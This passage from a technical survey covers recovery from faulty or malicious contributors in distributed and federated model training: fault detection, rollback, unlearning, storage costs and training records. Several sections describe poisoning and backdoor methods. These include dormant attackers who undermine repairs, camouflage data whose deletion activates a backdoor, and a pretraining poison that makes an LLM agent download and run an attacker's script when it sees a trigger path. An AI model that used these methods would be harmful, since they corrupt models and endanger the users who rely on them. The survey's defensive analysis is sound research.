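For models that always use the same input shapes, SCOUT certifies a checkpoint in memory after a single clean check. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, need more checks because the number of tokens reaching each subnetwork varies, and a fault may appear only at some token counts. For these models, SCOUT works through a list of K test shapes, one per check. For one layer size, Wang found that 16 shapes exercised every type of operation that occurred across 3,457 possible shapes.

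SCOUT saves a candidate checkpoint at the end of each clean cycle of K checks, but makes it the recovery point only after another clean cycle. The delay is necessary because a fault could begin just after the check that tests for it and corrupt the state before the cycle ends. The next cycle repeats that check and can reveal the fault.

This extra certainty makes the trusted checkpoint older. With 16 shapes and a check every 20 steps, a cycle takes 320 steps. A checkpoint is therefore 320 steps old when SCOUT verifies it, and almost 640 steps old when a newer one replaces it. If SCOUT had to test all 3,457 shapes, the trusted checkpoint's age would range from about 69,000 to 138,000 steps.

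The type of failure determines which checkpoint SCOUT uses. After a confirmed numerical error, it restores the verified checkpoint. If a machine is merely slow, SCOUT can use the latest checkpoint, because being slow does not imply that the machine's numbers are wrong. If a machine has disconnected, SCOUT cannot inspect that machine's part of the latest state, so it goes back to the verified checkpoint. After most other failures, it runs the whole list of tests and uses the latest checkpoint only if all pass.

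Wang tested SCOUT on up to 16 GPUs by adding faults in software. It found the faulty machine in all 344 tests with small numerical errors and raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs. In one recovery test, SCOUT saved a candidate checkpoint at step 2 and verified it after a clean check at step 4. Wang then introduced an error at step 5, and SCOUT correctly returned to step 2. Wang did not measure how much training SCOUT saves on a large cluster. SCOUT misses a fault that happens once and never recurs during a check.

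Faster detection would reduce the need for old checkpoints. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flag potentially harmful weight updates as they occur and recompute the latest step. This limited the damage from hardware errors in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. As with SafeSplit, an early alarm means training can safely return to the most recent earlier state, but only if no damage before then went undetected.

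### From faulty machines to dishonest contributors

An open run could adopt SCOUT's practice of separating the latest checkpoint from the latest verified one. But SCOUT's central test assumes that machines fail without trying to deceive anyone, and Wang states that the majority vote is not Byzantine agreement. A faulty chip is likely to repeat its mistake when a test recreates the conditions that caused it, but an attacker can calculate correctly during the test and send forged updates at other times. The attacker can also report the signature it expects from the honest machines.

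*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* handles deception better than a test on separate inputs because contributors must publish a hash of their actual gradient before they learn whose work the group will check. Such a test doesn't show whether a contributor's earlier update was honest. An attacker with enough identities could also outvote the honest machines, whereas Wang cites evidence that typically only one or two machines are faulty in a job with 9,600 GPUs.

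Even perfect recomputation would not prove that a model is free of poisoning. SCOUT's machines all start from the current weights, so if those weights contain a backdoor, the machines all compute the same result and the test passes. The test also passes if an attacker trained correctly on poisoned data. Detecting these attacks requires evidence about the data or the model's behaviour.

An operator could still hold each checkpoint as a candidate until enough time had passed for other checks to expose an attacker. Suppose detection delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 350 rounds, as in the earlier storage example. To reduce the chance that an attack under way when the checkpoint was saved is still undetected to 1%, the operator has to wait

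350 × ln(100) ≈ 1,612 rounds

Every verified checkpoint would then be at least that old, and restoring one would discard a period of training more than four times as long as the average detection delay. A backdoor that no check can detect would still pass verification, however long the operator waited.

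## Does recovery still work when detection is wrong or the attacker adapts?

Most tests of recovery methods assume that the operator has identified every attacker and nobody else, and that no attacker takes part in the repair. In practice, an operator will miss some attackers and expel some honest contributors, and an attacker who expects a recovery can prepare for it.

### What a recovery test should measure

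A convincing test measures the repaired model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, its attack success rate, how close it comes to a model retrained from scratch, and how many resources the repair used.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs shows whether a recovery method has undone untargeted damage and kept what the model learned from honest contributors, but it shows very little about a backdoor. In the digit tests by Zhao and colleagues, the backdoored model classified 97.8% of ordinary images correctly, the same as a model retrained without the attackers, yet the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. FAUN's repair removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy to 97.3%, so a comparison based only on accuracy would have favoured the poisoned model.

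The attack success rate should be compared with a clean model's rate, because a clean model sometimes chooses the attacker's target class too. Cao and colleagues exclude test inputs that really belong to that class, so a clean model should score close to zero. The tests of Crab included them, so a clean model scores about 10%. A low rate is evidence only about the trigger the researchers tested.

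Cao and colleagues measure efficiency by how often contributors have to compute new updates, while Zhao and colleagues measure running time. FedRecover did well on the first measure and poorly on the second, so relying on only one can be misleading.

### When some attackers stay in

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on digit classification with up to half of the attackers undetected. The missed attackers continued the Trim attack whenever the server requested a real update during the replay. FedRecover's error rate stayed almost the same as retraining's, except under plain averaging when detection missed 40% or more of the attackers. With 20 attackers among 100 contributors, a 40% miss rate leaves eight attackers among the 88 remaining.

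Cao and colleagues attribute this robustness to the small number of rounds in which missed attackers can send new updates. But missed attackers also affect the other rounds, because the server estimates their updates from the malicious ones they sent in the original run. Those malicious updates could also weaken abnormality fixing, because the server sets its threshold from the stored updates of everyone it has not expelled. If eight of 88 contributors are attackers, they supply 9% of the stored values, but only one in a million values may exceed the threshold. Large malicious values would therefore raise the threshold and let bad estimates through.

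It is also less reassuring for a recovered model to match a retrained one when attackers remain, because retraining includes their updates in every round and both models can be equally poisoned. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes this problem for centralised training. Retraining is the right standard when the operator knows which data is poisoned and can remove all of it. If some poison remains, the retrained model learns the trigger again.

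Potion therefore tries to remove the trigger's effect using only the poisoned examples the operator has found. It builds on SSD, an unlearning method that weakens weights that are much more important for the examples being removed than for the rest of the data. Schoepf and Foster report that Potion removes more of the poison than SSD and reduces the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. Such a method could do better than retraining when detection is incomplete. To measure that, researchers need to compare the repaired model with one that no attacker ever influenced, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real run.

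### Scaling up during the repair

The missed attackers in these tests did not change their behaviour because of FedRecover. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues let them adapt a backdoor attack. If m attackers took part in the original run and detection missed m′ of them, each one raised its scaling factor from λ to

λ·m/m′

If there are 20 attackers, each with an original factor of 10, and four are missed, the new factor is 50. The four missed attackers then have a combined factor of 200, the same as all 20 had originally.

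On digits with the trimmed mean, the adaptive attack slightly raised the recovered model's error rate as detection got worse, but the attack success rate stayed low. This aggregation rule favoured FedRecover because it discarded the highest and lowest fifth of values, enough to remove all the missed attackers' values however much they scaled them. Scaling helps an attacker most against plain averaging, but Cao and colleagues did not report results for the adaptive attack with that rule.

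Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same set-up in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* and found that the trimmed mean alone limited a backdoor attack by 20 attackers to a 1% success rate. The result of the adaptive test may therefore be due more to the aggregation rule than to FedRecover. Cao and colleagues left attacks designed for the whole sequence of training, detection and recovery to future work.

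### Attackers who wait for the repair

Cao and colleagues argued that an untargeted attacker cannot gain by adapting, because the Trim attack is already optimal during recovery. Wang and colleagues found a stronger attack, BadUnlearn, which aims to make the repaired model resemble the poisoned one. The attackers behave honestly throughout the original run, so the operator has no grounds for expelling them before the repair. They send malicious updates only when the server asks for new work during the repair.

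In the tests, 20 of 100 contributors attacked the original run on digits, and the server removed all of them. Of the 80 who remained, 16 were dormant attackers. The table shows the share of test images that each model got wrong when the first group had used the Trim attack:

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, repair not attacked | FedRecover, Trim attack on the repair | FedRecover, BadUnlearn |
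|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23% | 5% | 6% | 24% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 15% | 39% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 16% | 23% |

The BadUnlearn attack cancelled almost all the benefit of the repair. It was nearly as effective when the attackers knew neither the honest updates nor the aggregation rule, with error rates of 22%, 38% and 23%. In a test with FLAME, an aggregation rule that filters out suspected attackers, the repair raised the model's error rate from 6% to 21%.

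A backdoor survived in the same way under plain averaging. After the repair, the model misclassified only 4% of ordinary images, but the trigger still worked 98% of the time. With the median and the trimmed mean, the trigger worked 2% to 3% of the time, but these rules had already blocked the backdoor in the original run, so the dormant attackers had almost nothing to preserve.

Wang and colleagues did not test retraining from scratch against BadUnlearn. It might have done no better than FedRecover, because the server would still request updates from the 16 dormant attackers in every round. The attack formula, as printed, makes the combined update resemble the poisoned model's weights. But the server subtracts that update, which would push the new model away from the poisoned one, so the experiments presumably used a different version of the formula.

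Wang and colleagues propose UnlearnGuard as a defence. It estimates updates as FedRecover does, but collects real ones from contributors only in the first few rounds and when an estimate fails a check. In one version, an estimate passes if its largest distance from any of the contributor's recent stored updates is no greater than the largest distance between any two of those updates. If the stored values for a weight are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the largest distance between them is 0.5. An estimate of 1.4 passes, but 1.8 fails because it is 0.8 away from the lowest value. Another version compares directions and adjusts the length of the estimate to match past updates.

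Under BadUnlearn, the distance version had error rates of 7% to 14% and the direction version 6% to 9%. The backdoor succeeded no more than 1% of the time with either version. When the attackers knew how the check worked, the highest error rates were 16% for the distance version and 8% for the direction version.

UnlearnGuard checks the server's estimates but not the real updates, which an attacker can still forge. It probably works because it uses few real updates, and because attackers who were dormant in the original run left honest updates from which the server can make its estimates. It might work less well against attackers who poisoned the original run and escaped detection. All the tests used digit data.

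### When removal activates a backdoor

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that works only after the operator repairs the model. The attacker contributes some examples that create the backdoor and others, called camouflage, that cancel it. Suppose the backdoor examples raise the model's score for the target class by 2 whenever the trigger is present, and the camouflage lowers it by 2. The trigger then has no effect, so a test would not detect the backdoor. If the operator removes the camouflage, the trigger raises the score by 2 and the backdoor works.

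*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack of this kind in which the backdoor examples carry correct labels, so a check for mislabelled data does not find them. The attacker activates the backdoor by asking the model's owner to delete the camouflage. *BadFU* (2025) applies the idea to federated learning, and *FedMUA* (2025) studies targeted attacks on federated models through malicious deletion requests.

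After a poisoning attack, the operator decides which contributors to remove. The attacker would therefore have to get the operator to remove the contributor whose camouflage examples keep the backdoor inactive, and could do so by sending an obviously bad update under that contributor's name. Retraining from scratch without that contributor would still produce an active backdoor, because the training data would include the backdoor examples but not the camouflage. A test that measured only how closely the recovered model matched a retrained one would therefore count the recovery as successful despite the active backdoor.

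### Honest contributors removed by mistake

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest contributors than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contributors are malicious, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. The operator would expel 40 attackers and about 48 honest contributors, and 10 attackers would remain.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with up to half of the honest contributors wrongly removed. FedRecover still matched retraining closely and saved about as much work as it did without those errors. But the retraining also excluded those contributors, so the comparison does not measure how much their removal harmed the model. The digit task is also an easy test, because the 40 remaining honest contributors would still have had plenty of examples of every digit.

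Wrongly excluding an honest contributor does more damage when that contributor has data nobody else has, and such contributors are also the most likely to look suspicious. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), a survey, notes that robust aggregation rules assess contributors by how well their updates perform or how much those updates differ from the rest, although unusual data is often valuable for training. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) calls contributors with skewed data "poor clients" and says it is unfair that such defences exclude them.

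Average accuracy can hide the accuracy lost by removing contributors. Suppose two contributors hold all the photographs of a road sign that makes up 1% of the test images. If removing them cuts accuracy on that sign from 90% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points. A recovery test should therefore report accuracy for each class or group as well as the average.

Romandini and colleagues allow for this risk in FedUP, which sets to zero the weights on which honest and malicious updates conflict most. When contributors have different data, the remaining ones may be unable to restore what the model had learned from a single contributor, so FedUP removes about 5% of the weights in the layers it prunes, compared with about 10% when the data are similar. However, removing fewer weights may leave more of an actual attack in place.

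*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what a wrongly accused contributor can lose, including reputation, payment and the chance to take part in future work. It suggests that developers consider whether excluding an honest contributor does more harm than missing an attacker. This depends on the attack, since a missed attacker does more lasting harm if it has planted a backdoor. An operator can pause a suspected contributor on weaker evidence than it would need to remove their past work, because a pause is easier to reverse.

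### Training on with clean data

An operator could avoid recovery methods by expelling the attackers and continuing to train the current model on clean data. Romandini and colleagues found that this removes an attack's effects slowly, though faster when contributors have different data, because more varied updates overwrite more of those effects. Sun and colleagues had found that attacks were instead harder to remove when data differed, so the similarity of contributors' data is a poor guide to how long a repair will take.

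If the operator has clean data of its own, it can train on that. Matching FedRecover this way took about 1,000 clean digits, which Cao and colleagues regard as a lot of data, but that is less than 2% of the 60,000 training images. It also requires less computation. Going through 1,000 images 100 times means processing 100,000 images, compared with 600,000 for FedRecover and about five million for retraining. An operator with representative clean data would have little reason to use FedRecover on a task like this, but in federated learning the operator rarely has such data.

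Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including continued training on clean data, and allowed each up to a tenth of the original training computation. Continued training worked well against untargeted poisoning. With 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, accuracy was 69.6%. Ten more passes over the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poisoned examples, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

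Continued training was much less effective against targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify particular inputs. Ordinary accuracy stayed high, but the attack typically still worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues also trained a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, and during training they planted a backdoor triggered by a word such as "Disney". None of the methods they tried on this model removed the backdoor. Gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

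Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. Poisoned examples may move the model further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a short repair cannot fully undo the shift. The poisoned examples may also move the model at right angles to the directions in which clean examples push it. For example, if poisoning moves only the second of two weights, by 3, and clean training changes only the first, the second stays off by 3 however long training continues.

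This is the same problem as with the flat directions described earlier. Pawelczyk and colleagues found support for both explanations in linear and logistic regression, which are simple models with a single best solution. The evidence for large neural networks is less direct.

### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

Post-training, which teaches a pretrained language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 2% of the example answers used for fine-tuning planted a trigger that worked more than 90% of the time. After further training on clean data with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, a separate scoring model rated answers with and without the trigger as about equally harmful, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect.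 This result is for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more durable backdoor. The researchers, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. A file path containing the word "anthropic" was meant to trigger the agent to download a script from the attacker's website and run it.

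All the post-training data were clean. The models were trained first on about 144,000 example answers, then with DPO on safety data, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The four-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. These rates count an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. In a single attempt, the final model produced it 50.9% of the time. The 92.7% and 50.9% figures are averages over three training runs, which ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% for 32 attempts and from 37.2% to 61.8% for one.

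As with the digits, ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On a test set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command.

The result depended heavily on the form of the poison. The successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. When the poison consisted of example conversations showing the behaviour, the final success rate was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean example answers can overwrite a learned response more easily than a learned belief. A rare string of symbols worked less well as a trigger than the file path, with a success rate of 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% in a single attempt. The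 file-path backdoor was also weaker in smaller models. Over 32 attempts, it succeeded on 51.9% of prompts at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

The study leaves open whether other clean training could remove such a backdoor, because its post-training used only about 6% as much GPU time as pretraining and was meant to teach new skills, not to repair the model. Post-training made the backdoor easier to trigger, because the models had to learn the conversation format before they could act on what they had read. In one run, the backdoor's success rate over 32 attempts rose from 1.3% after pretraining to at least 83.8% after the first stage of clean post-training. An operator who tested that model for the backdoor before post-training would probably have judged it clean.

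## Could this work for a large language model trained over the internet?

The tests of selective rollback described so far used small networks, mostly image classifiers. Covenant-72B is a good case for judging whether the same methods could work at a much larger scale, because it had 72 billion parameters and open participation, and its paper gives enough detail to estimate the storage and computing time a recovery would take.

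### How many contributors there were

At least 70 different contributors had an update accepted over the whole run, but at most 20 contributors' updates counted in any one round, and the average was 16.9. This is why accounts of the run's size differ. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) mentions more than 70 contributors, while Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, an AI research newsletter, mentions about 20.

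Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound because they counted identity numbers on the Bittensor blockchain, and a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could also hold several numbers, so the true figure might be below 70.

Later in 2026, Cruz's *Orion-100B* reported training a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, over the internet. That run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. It used 48 GPUs in five American data centres and did not accept untrusted contributors. The same developers had tried open participation in June 2025 with a 15-billion-parameter model, but the run failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks. BlockEden.xyz describes plans from April 2026 for a trillion-parameter run on the network that hosted Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs that both let anyone join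 and finished training.

It was still small by the standards of leading AI companies. Clark estimates that it used about 160 chips at a time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for the most advanced models.

### What the run did about bad updates

Covenant-72B relied on prevention. Gauntlet scored and ranked the contributors, and the software rescaled their updates so that none could dominate. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted an update in each round, and about three in ten submissions had no effect on the model. That share doesn't measure how many were malicious, because the organisers deliberately kept more contributors active than they needed, to replace anyone who left. The paper does not report how many attacks there were, and it evaluates the model on ordinary benchmarks, which would not reveal a backdoor.

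Lidin and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model, but do not describe any rollback or a procedure for one. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, they reduced η from 1 to 0.65 and continued from the current model.

### How much storage a full history needs

Each update contained 64 values for every block of 4,096 weights. A value took 2 bits and its position in the block another 12, which makes 896 bits, or 112 bytes, per block. The model had 72,747,327,488 weights, so one update took up

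(72,747,327,488 / 4,096) × 112 bytes ≈ 1.99 GB

The same update with 32 bits for every weight would have taken 291 GB, 146 times as much, which matches the compression ratio in the paper. The paper reports 70 seconds of communication per round with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second, but downloading 20 of the compressed updates at that speed would take more than ten minutes. It would take 80 seconds at 500 megabytes per second, so "megabits" may be a mistake for "megabytes".

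The table gives the estimated storage for the whole run, based on 6,190 rounds with the average number of contributors in each, 32 bits for every number in the model and the private state, and one copy of everything. It leaves out small extras such as file headers.

| What the operator stores | Size of each item | Number of items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model after every round | 291 GB | 6,190 | 1,801 TB |
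| The model every 50 rounds | 291 GB | 124 | 36 TB |
| Every update that counted | 1.99 GB | 104,611 | 208 TB |
| Every submitted update | 1.99 GB | 151,036 | 300 TB |
| Contributors' private state every 50 rounds | 873 GB | 2,096 | 1,830 TB |

The operator would not need to save the model after every round, because it could rebuild the model at any later point by loading an earlier checkpoint and applying the stored updates in order. Keeping the rejected updates as well would help with a replay that leaves out the attacker, because Gauntlet might then have accepted somebody else's update, and the median size used for rescaling would have been different.

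Storing a checkpoint every 50 rounds and all the submitted updates would take 336 TB. At an assumed price of $15 per terabyte per month, this would cost about $5,000 a month by the end of the run, which is affordable compared with the cost of training. A round took about 21 minutes, so 6,190 rounds would last 91 days. Cruz puts the price of the eight GPUs that each contributor needed at about $50 an hour, which gives a total of roughly $1.8 million across all contributors.

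However, the operator would have to copy each update as it arrived. In Covenant-72B, contributors uploaded their updates to their own cloud storage accounts, so an attacker could later delete the evidence.

The private state would be much harder to collect. It consists of the two Adam averages and the buffer of changes that compression left out. Uploading 873 GB would take 2.2 hours at 110 megabytes per second, or about 18 hours if the paper's upload limit was actually 110 megabits per second. The operator also could not easily tell whether a contributor had sent its true state.

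### Storing only the weights that changed

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how small a model's history can be under favourable conditions. Their system, PULSESync, sends new weights from the machines that train a language model by reinforcement learning to those that generate text for the training.

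The text-generating machines use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A change of less than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in rounding. At a typical learning rate for this kind of training, a weight of 0.1 moves by about 0.000003 per step, so its rounded value may take 130 steps to change. About 99% of the rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next. PULSESync saves the positions and new values of the weights that do change.

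For a model with seven billion parameters, a full copy took 14 GB and a file of changes averaged 108 MB. With a full copy every k steps, the storage for n steps is

⌈n/k⌉ × 14 GB + n × 0.108 GB

Storing 1,000 steps this way, with a full copy every 50, takes 388 GB (280 GB for the full copies and 108 GB for the files of changed weights), compared with 14,000 GB for a full copy at every step. To restore a particular step, a machine loads the last full copy before it and overwrites the changed weights, one file at a time. Because the files contain the new values themselves, no rounding errors build up. In the live tests, every reconstructed model matched the original exactly.

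PULSESync would need changes before an operator could use it for rollback. It saves only the rounded weights, while the trainer works with a more precise copy and an optimiser state. A weight of 1.003 on the trainer is saved as 1.0, so restoring it could erase a thousand steps of slow progress. By default, PULSESync also keeps only the newest 100 files of changes and the newest ten full copies, plus any older full copy those files still need. With a full copy every 50 steps, ten copies go back less than 500 steps, so an attack discovered more than 500 steps after it began might leave no clean copy.

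The savings would also be smaller in a run like Covenant-72B. Its peak learning rate was 40 times as high, and each round combined 30 steps, so local training would visibly change many more weights. Compression kept only 64 values per block from each of 17 contributors, so at most 27% of the shared model's weights could change in a round. The updates that counted in an average round took up 34 GB, or 12% of the size of the full model, whereas PULSESync's files of changes took up less than 1%.

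### How much training a replay could save

Suppose the attack in the rollback example, which lasted from round 1,131 to round 1,480, had happened during the training of Covenant-72B. The table shows the estimated time contributors would have to train to get back to round 1,480, at 21 minutes and 10 seconds per round.

| Method | Rounds of new training | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 1,480 | 21.8 days |
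| Plain rollback to round 1,100 | 380 | 5.6 days |
| Reusing stored updates up to round 1,131, then retraining | 349 | 5.1 days |
| FedRecover from the initial model | 171 | 2.5 days |
| FedRecover from round 1,131 | 57 | 20 hours |

With 16.9 contributors at $50 an hour each, plain rollback would cost about $113,000. The FedRecover rows use the same schedule of real updates as the original tests. They are best cases because they assume the estimates are good enough and take no time to compute.

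Even then, if FedRecover started from the initial model, it would need more new training than plain rollback from about round 3,600 onwards. The amount of new training it needs would grow with the length of the run, while plain rollback would still discard 380 rounds. Late in a long run, FedRecover therefore makes sense only if it starts from a later clean state.

### What leaves with a contributor

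FedRecover requires the original contributors to recompute some of their updates. In Covenant-72B, many contributors would have left by the time of a recovery. In federated learning, their data would have left with them, but Covenant-72B assigned each contributor a known portion of public text, so the operator could give a departed contributor's portion to someone else.

The replacement would not have the original contributor's private state. The missing Adam averages would matter only briefly, because Covenant-72B multiplied the old momentum by 0.9 and the old variance by 0.95 at each step. After one round of 30 steps, only 4% of the old momentum and 21% of the old variance remained. The buffer of unsent changes lasted longer. It lost only 5% per round, so half of an unsent change would remain after about 14 rounds.

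The buffers would also cause trouble after a plain rollback, because contributors who kept them would go on sending changes computed on the poisoned model. The operator could tell everyone to clear their buffers, but could not see whether they had.

### Estimating curvature from compressed updates

FedRecover estimates what a contributor would have sent by comparing how much the model and the contributor's update have changed. This works best if a small change in the model leads to a small change in the update, which may not be true with compression.

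Suppose a change has to be at least 2.0 to be among the 64 largest in its block. In the original run, a contributor's change to one weight was 2.1, so the contributor sent it. In the replay, the weight is 0.1 lower and the change is 1.9, so the contributor sends nothing for that weight. The real change fell by 0.2, which implies a curvature of 2, but the update the operator sees fell by 2.1, which implies a curvature of 21. Rounding each value to two bits adds more error.

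FedRecover would also need more memory. It keeps two pairs of differences per contributor, and each pair consists of two lists as long as the model. For Covenant-72B, that would be up to 1.16 TB per contributor, or about 20 TB for 17 contributors, and the server would have to process all of it for every estimated round. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover only on very small networks, so their results are weak evidence of whether its estimates would be accurate enough here.

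### Checking work on different machines

An operator who suspects a contributor could ask others to repeat its work. But honest machines may get slightly different results, and compression can magnify the differences. If two changes are almost equal in size, a tiny rounding error can determine which is among the 64 largest.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, found a way around this for text generation. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Untrusted contributors wrote the answers, and a trusted cluster used them to update the weights. Each contributor also sent a short fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A trusted validator ran the finished text through the model and checked whether its own values were close enough to the fingerprints. Checking the text was up to 100 times as fast as generating it, because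 the validator did not have to produce the tokens one by one. Making the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%.

The method tolerates the usual differences in results between GPUs but can still detect that a contributor used the wrong model. It does not check training. Covenant-72B contributors trained for 30 steps before sending each update, and small differences could grow over those steps. A check loose enough to accept results from honest machines might also accept a small malicious change. Gensyn's RepOps library would remove the differences, but OPEN-1B, the model trained with it, was far smaller than Covenant-72B.

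### What checksums and signatures prove

The operator also has to make sure that everyone restores the same checkpoint. In INTELLECT-2, trusted relay servers passed each new set of weights to the contributors, together with a checksum from the training cluster. Contributors calculated the checksum of the file they received and discarded the file if the two did not match. This catches damage in transit, but the paper does not describe a signature on the checksum, so a dishonest relay could have replaced both the weights and the checksum.

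PULSESync closes this gap with a cryptographic signature. The trainer signs a list of checksums with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list came from the trainer. Someone who controls the storage cannot forge the signature without the secret key.

A valid signature shows that the trainer published a particular file and that nobody has altered it since. The model could still be poisoned, because the trainer may have accepted a poisoned update before signing the checkpoint.

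Contributors also can't tell from a signature on an old checkpoint that they should go back to it. PULSESync's text-generating machines always move to the newest available step. INTELLECT-2's relays kept only the last five checkpoints to avoid running out of disk space, and answers from older models were usually rejected. In systems like these, an attacker could offer a genuine but outdated checkpoint to hold up training. The operator would therefore also need to sign the rollback order, including which checkpoint to load and which round to continue from.

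### What a training record proves

A record of the training itself can provide stronger evidence. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program on the trainer's machine that records short fingerprints of the weights, optimiser state and data before each step, and of the weights and optimiser state after it. The program signs every entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. After each step, a random number determines whether the program must replay the step and compare the result, so the trainer cannot know in advance which steps will be checked.

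If the program replays each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Liu and Sharma used p = 1%. The chance of catching at least one false step is then 1% if there is one, 63% if there are 100 and 99% if there are 459. In their tests, the system almost always detected false data when the amount was large enough for a known poisoning attack, but they spread that data evenly over the run. An attacker who made a large malicious change in a single step would usually escape the replay.

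The tests covered language models with 100 million to two billion parameters. For the largest, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot imitate or alter the recording program, which runs in a disguised form on the trainer's machine. The formal proofs instead assume a stronger cryptographic link.

In a run like Covenant-72B, each contributor could keep such a record of its local training. A contributor that forged all 30 steps in every round would have a 99% chance of being caught within 16 rounds, far sooner than in the rollback example. This is an extrapolation, because the system has not been tested with many separate contributors or on a model of that size. The organisers would also have to stop contributors from using their own extra data, which Gauntlet deliberately allows.

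The record would also be useful after an attack. If someone found a poisoned document, the operator could search the data fingerprints for the first step that used it and choose a checkpoint from before that step. Without the record, the operator usually has to guess when the poisoning began.

A complete and correct record does not show that the data are harmless, because every replay would also match if a contributor trained as instructed on poisoned text. A rollback would also interrupt the record, because the restored model would not match the state after the last recorded step. The operator would have to start a new record from the restored checkpoint or record the rollback as a separate step.

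### Who orders a rollback

Contributors to Covenant-72B each updated their own copy of the model, so a rollback would work only if all of them loaded the same old checkpoint. Gauntlet checks for out-of-sync models, so it could exclude updates from anyone who refused. In practice, whoever controlled the validator would decide whether to roll back. The organisers had already used similar power when fewer contributors than expected took part, keeping the local learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run.

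INTELLECT-2 was also centrally coordinated. Jaghouar and colleagues see this as a weakness, because the coordinating server can fail and everyone has to trust it, and they plan to switch to a peer-to-peer network. That would leave no obvious party to order a rollback. A vote among contributors would be a poor substitute if one attacker could register several identities and cast several votes. Honest contributors might also vote against a rollback if it meant losing their rewards.

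Covenant-72B's contributors earned rewards during the run, so in the rollback example the honest ones would already have been paid for the 380 rounds that the operator discarded. Taking the money back would punish them for somebody else's attack. If they kept it, the operator would pay for the same rounds twice, which would cost about $113,000 if the rewards covered only the price of their GPUs.

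Recovering money from the attacker is easier if the operator still holds some of it. INTELLECT-2 penalised and expelled contributors whose answers failed its checks, but those checks usually took about a minute, whereas a backdoor may take weeks to find. If detection took 350 rounds on average, with the exponential distribution used earlier, the operator would have to hold back payments for 1,612 rounds to have a 99% chance of finding an attack before paying the attacker. At Covenant-72B's pace, that is 24 days, during which honest contributors would have to cover their own costs of about $1,200 a day.
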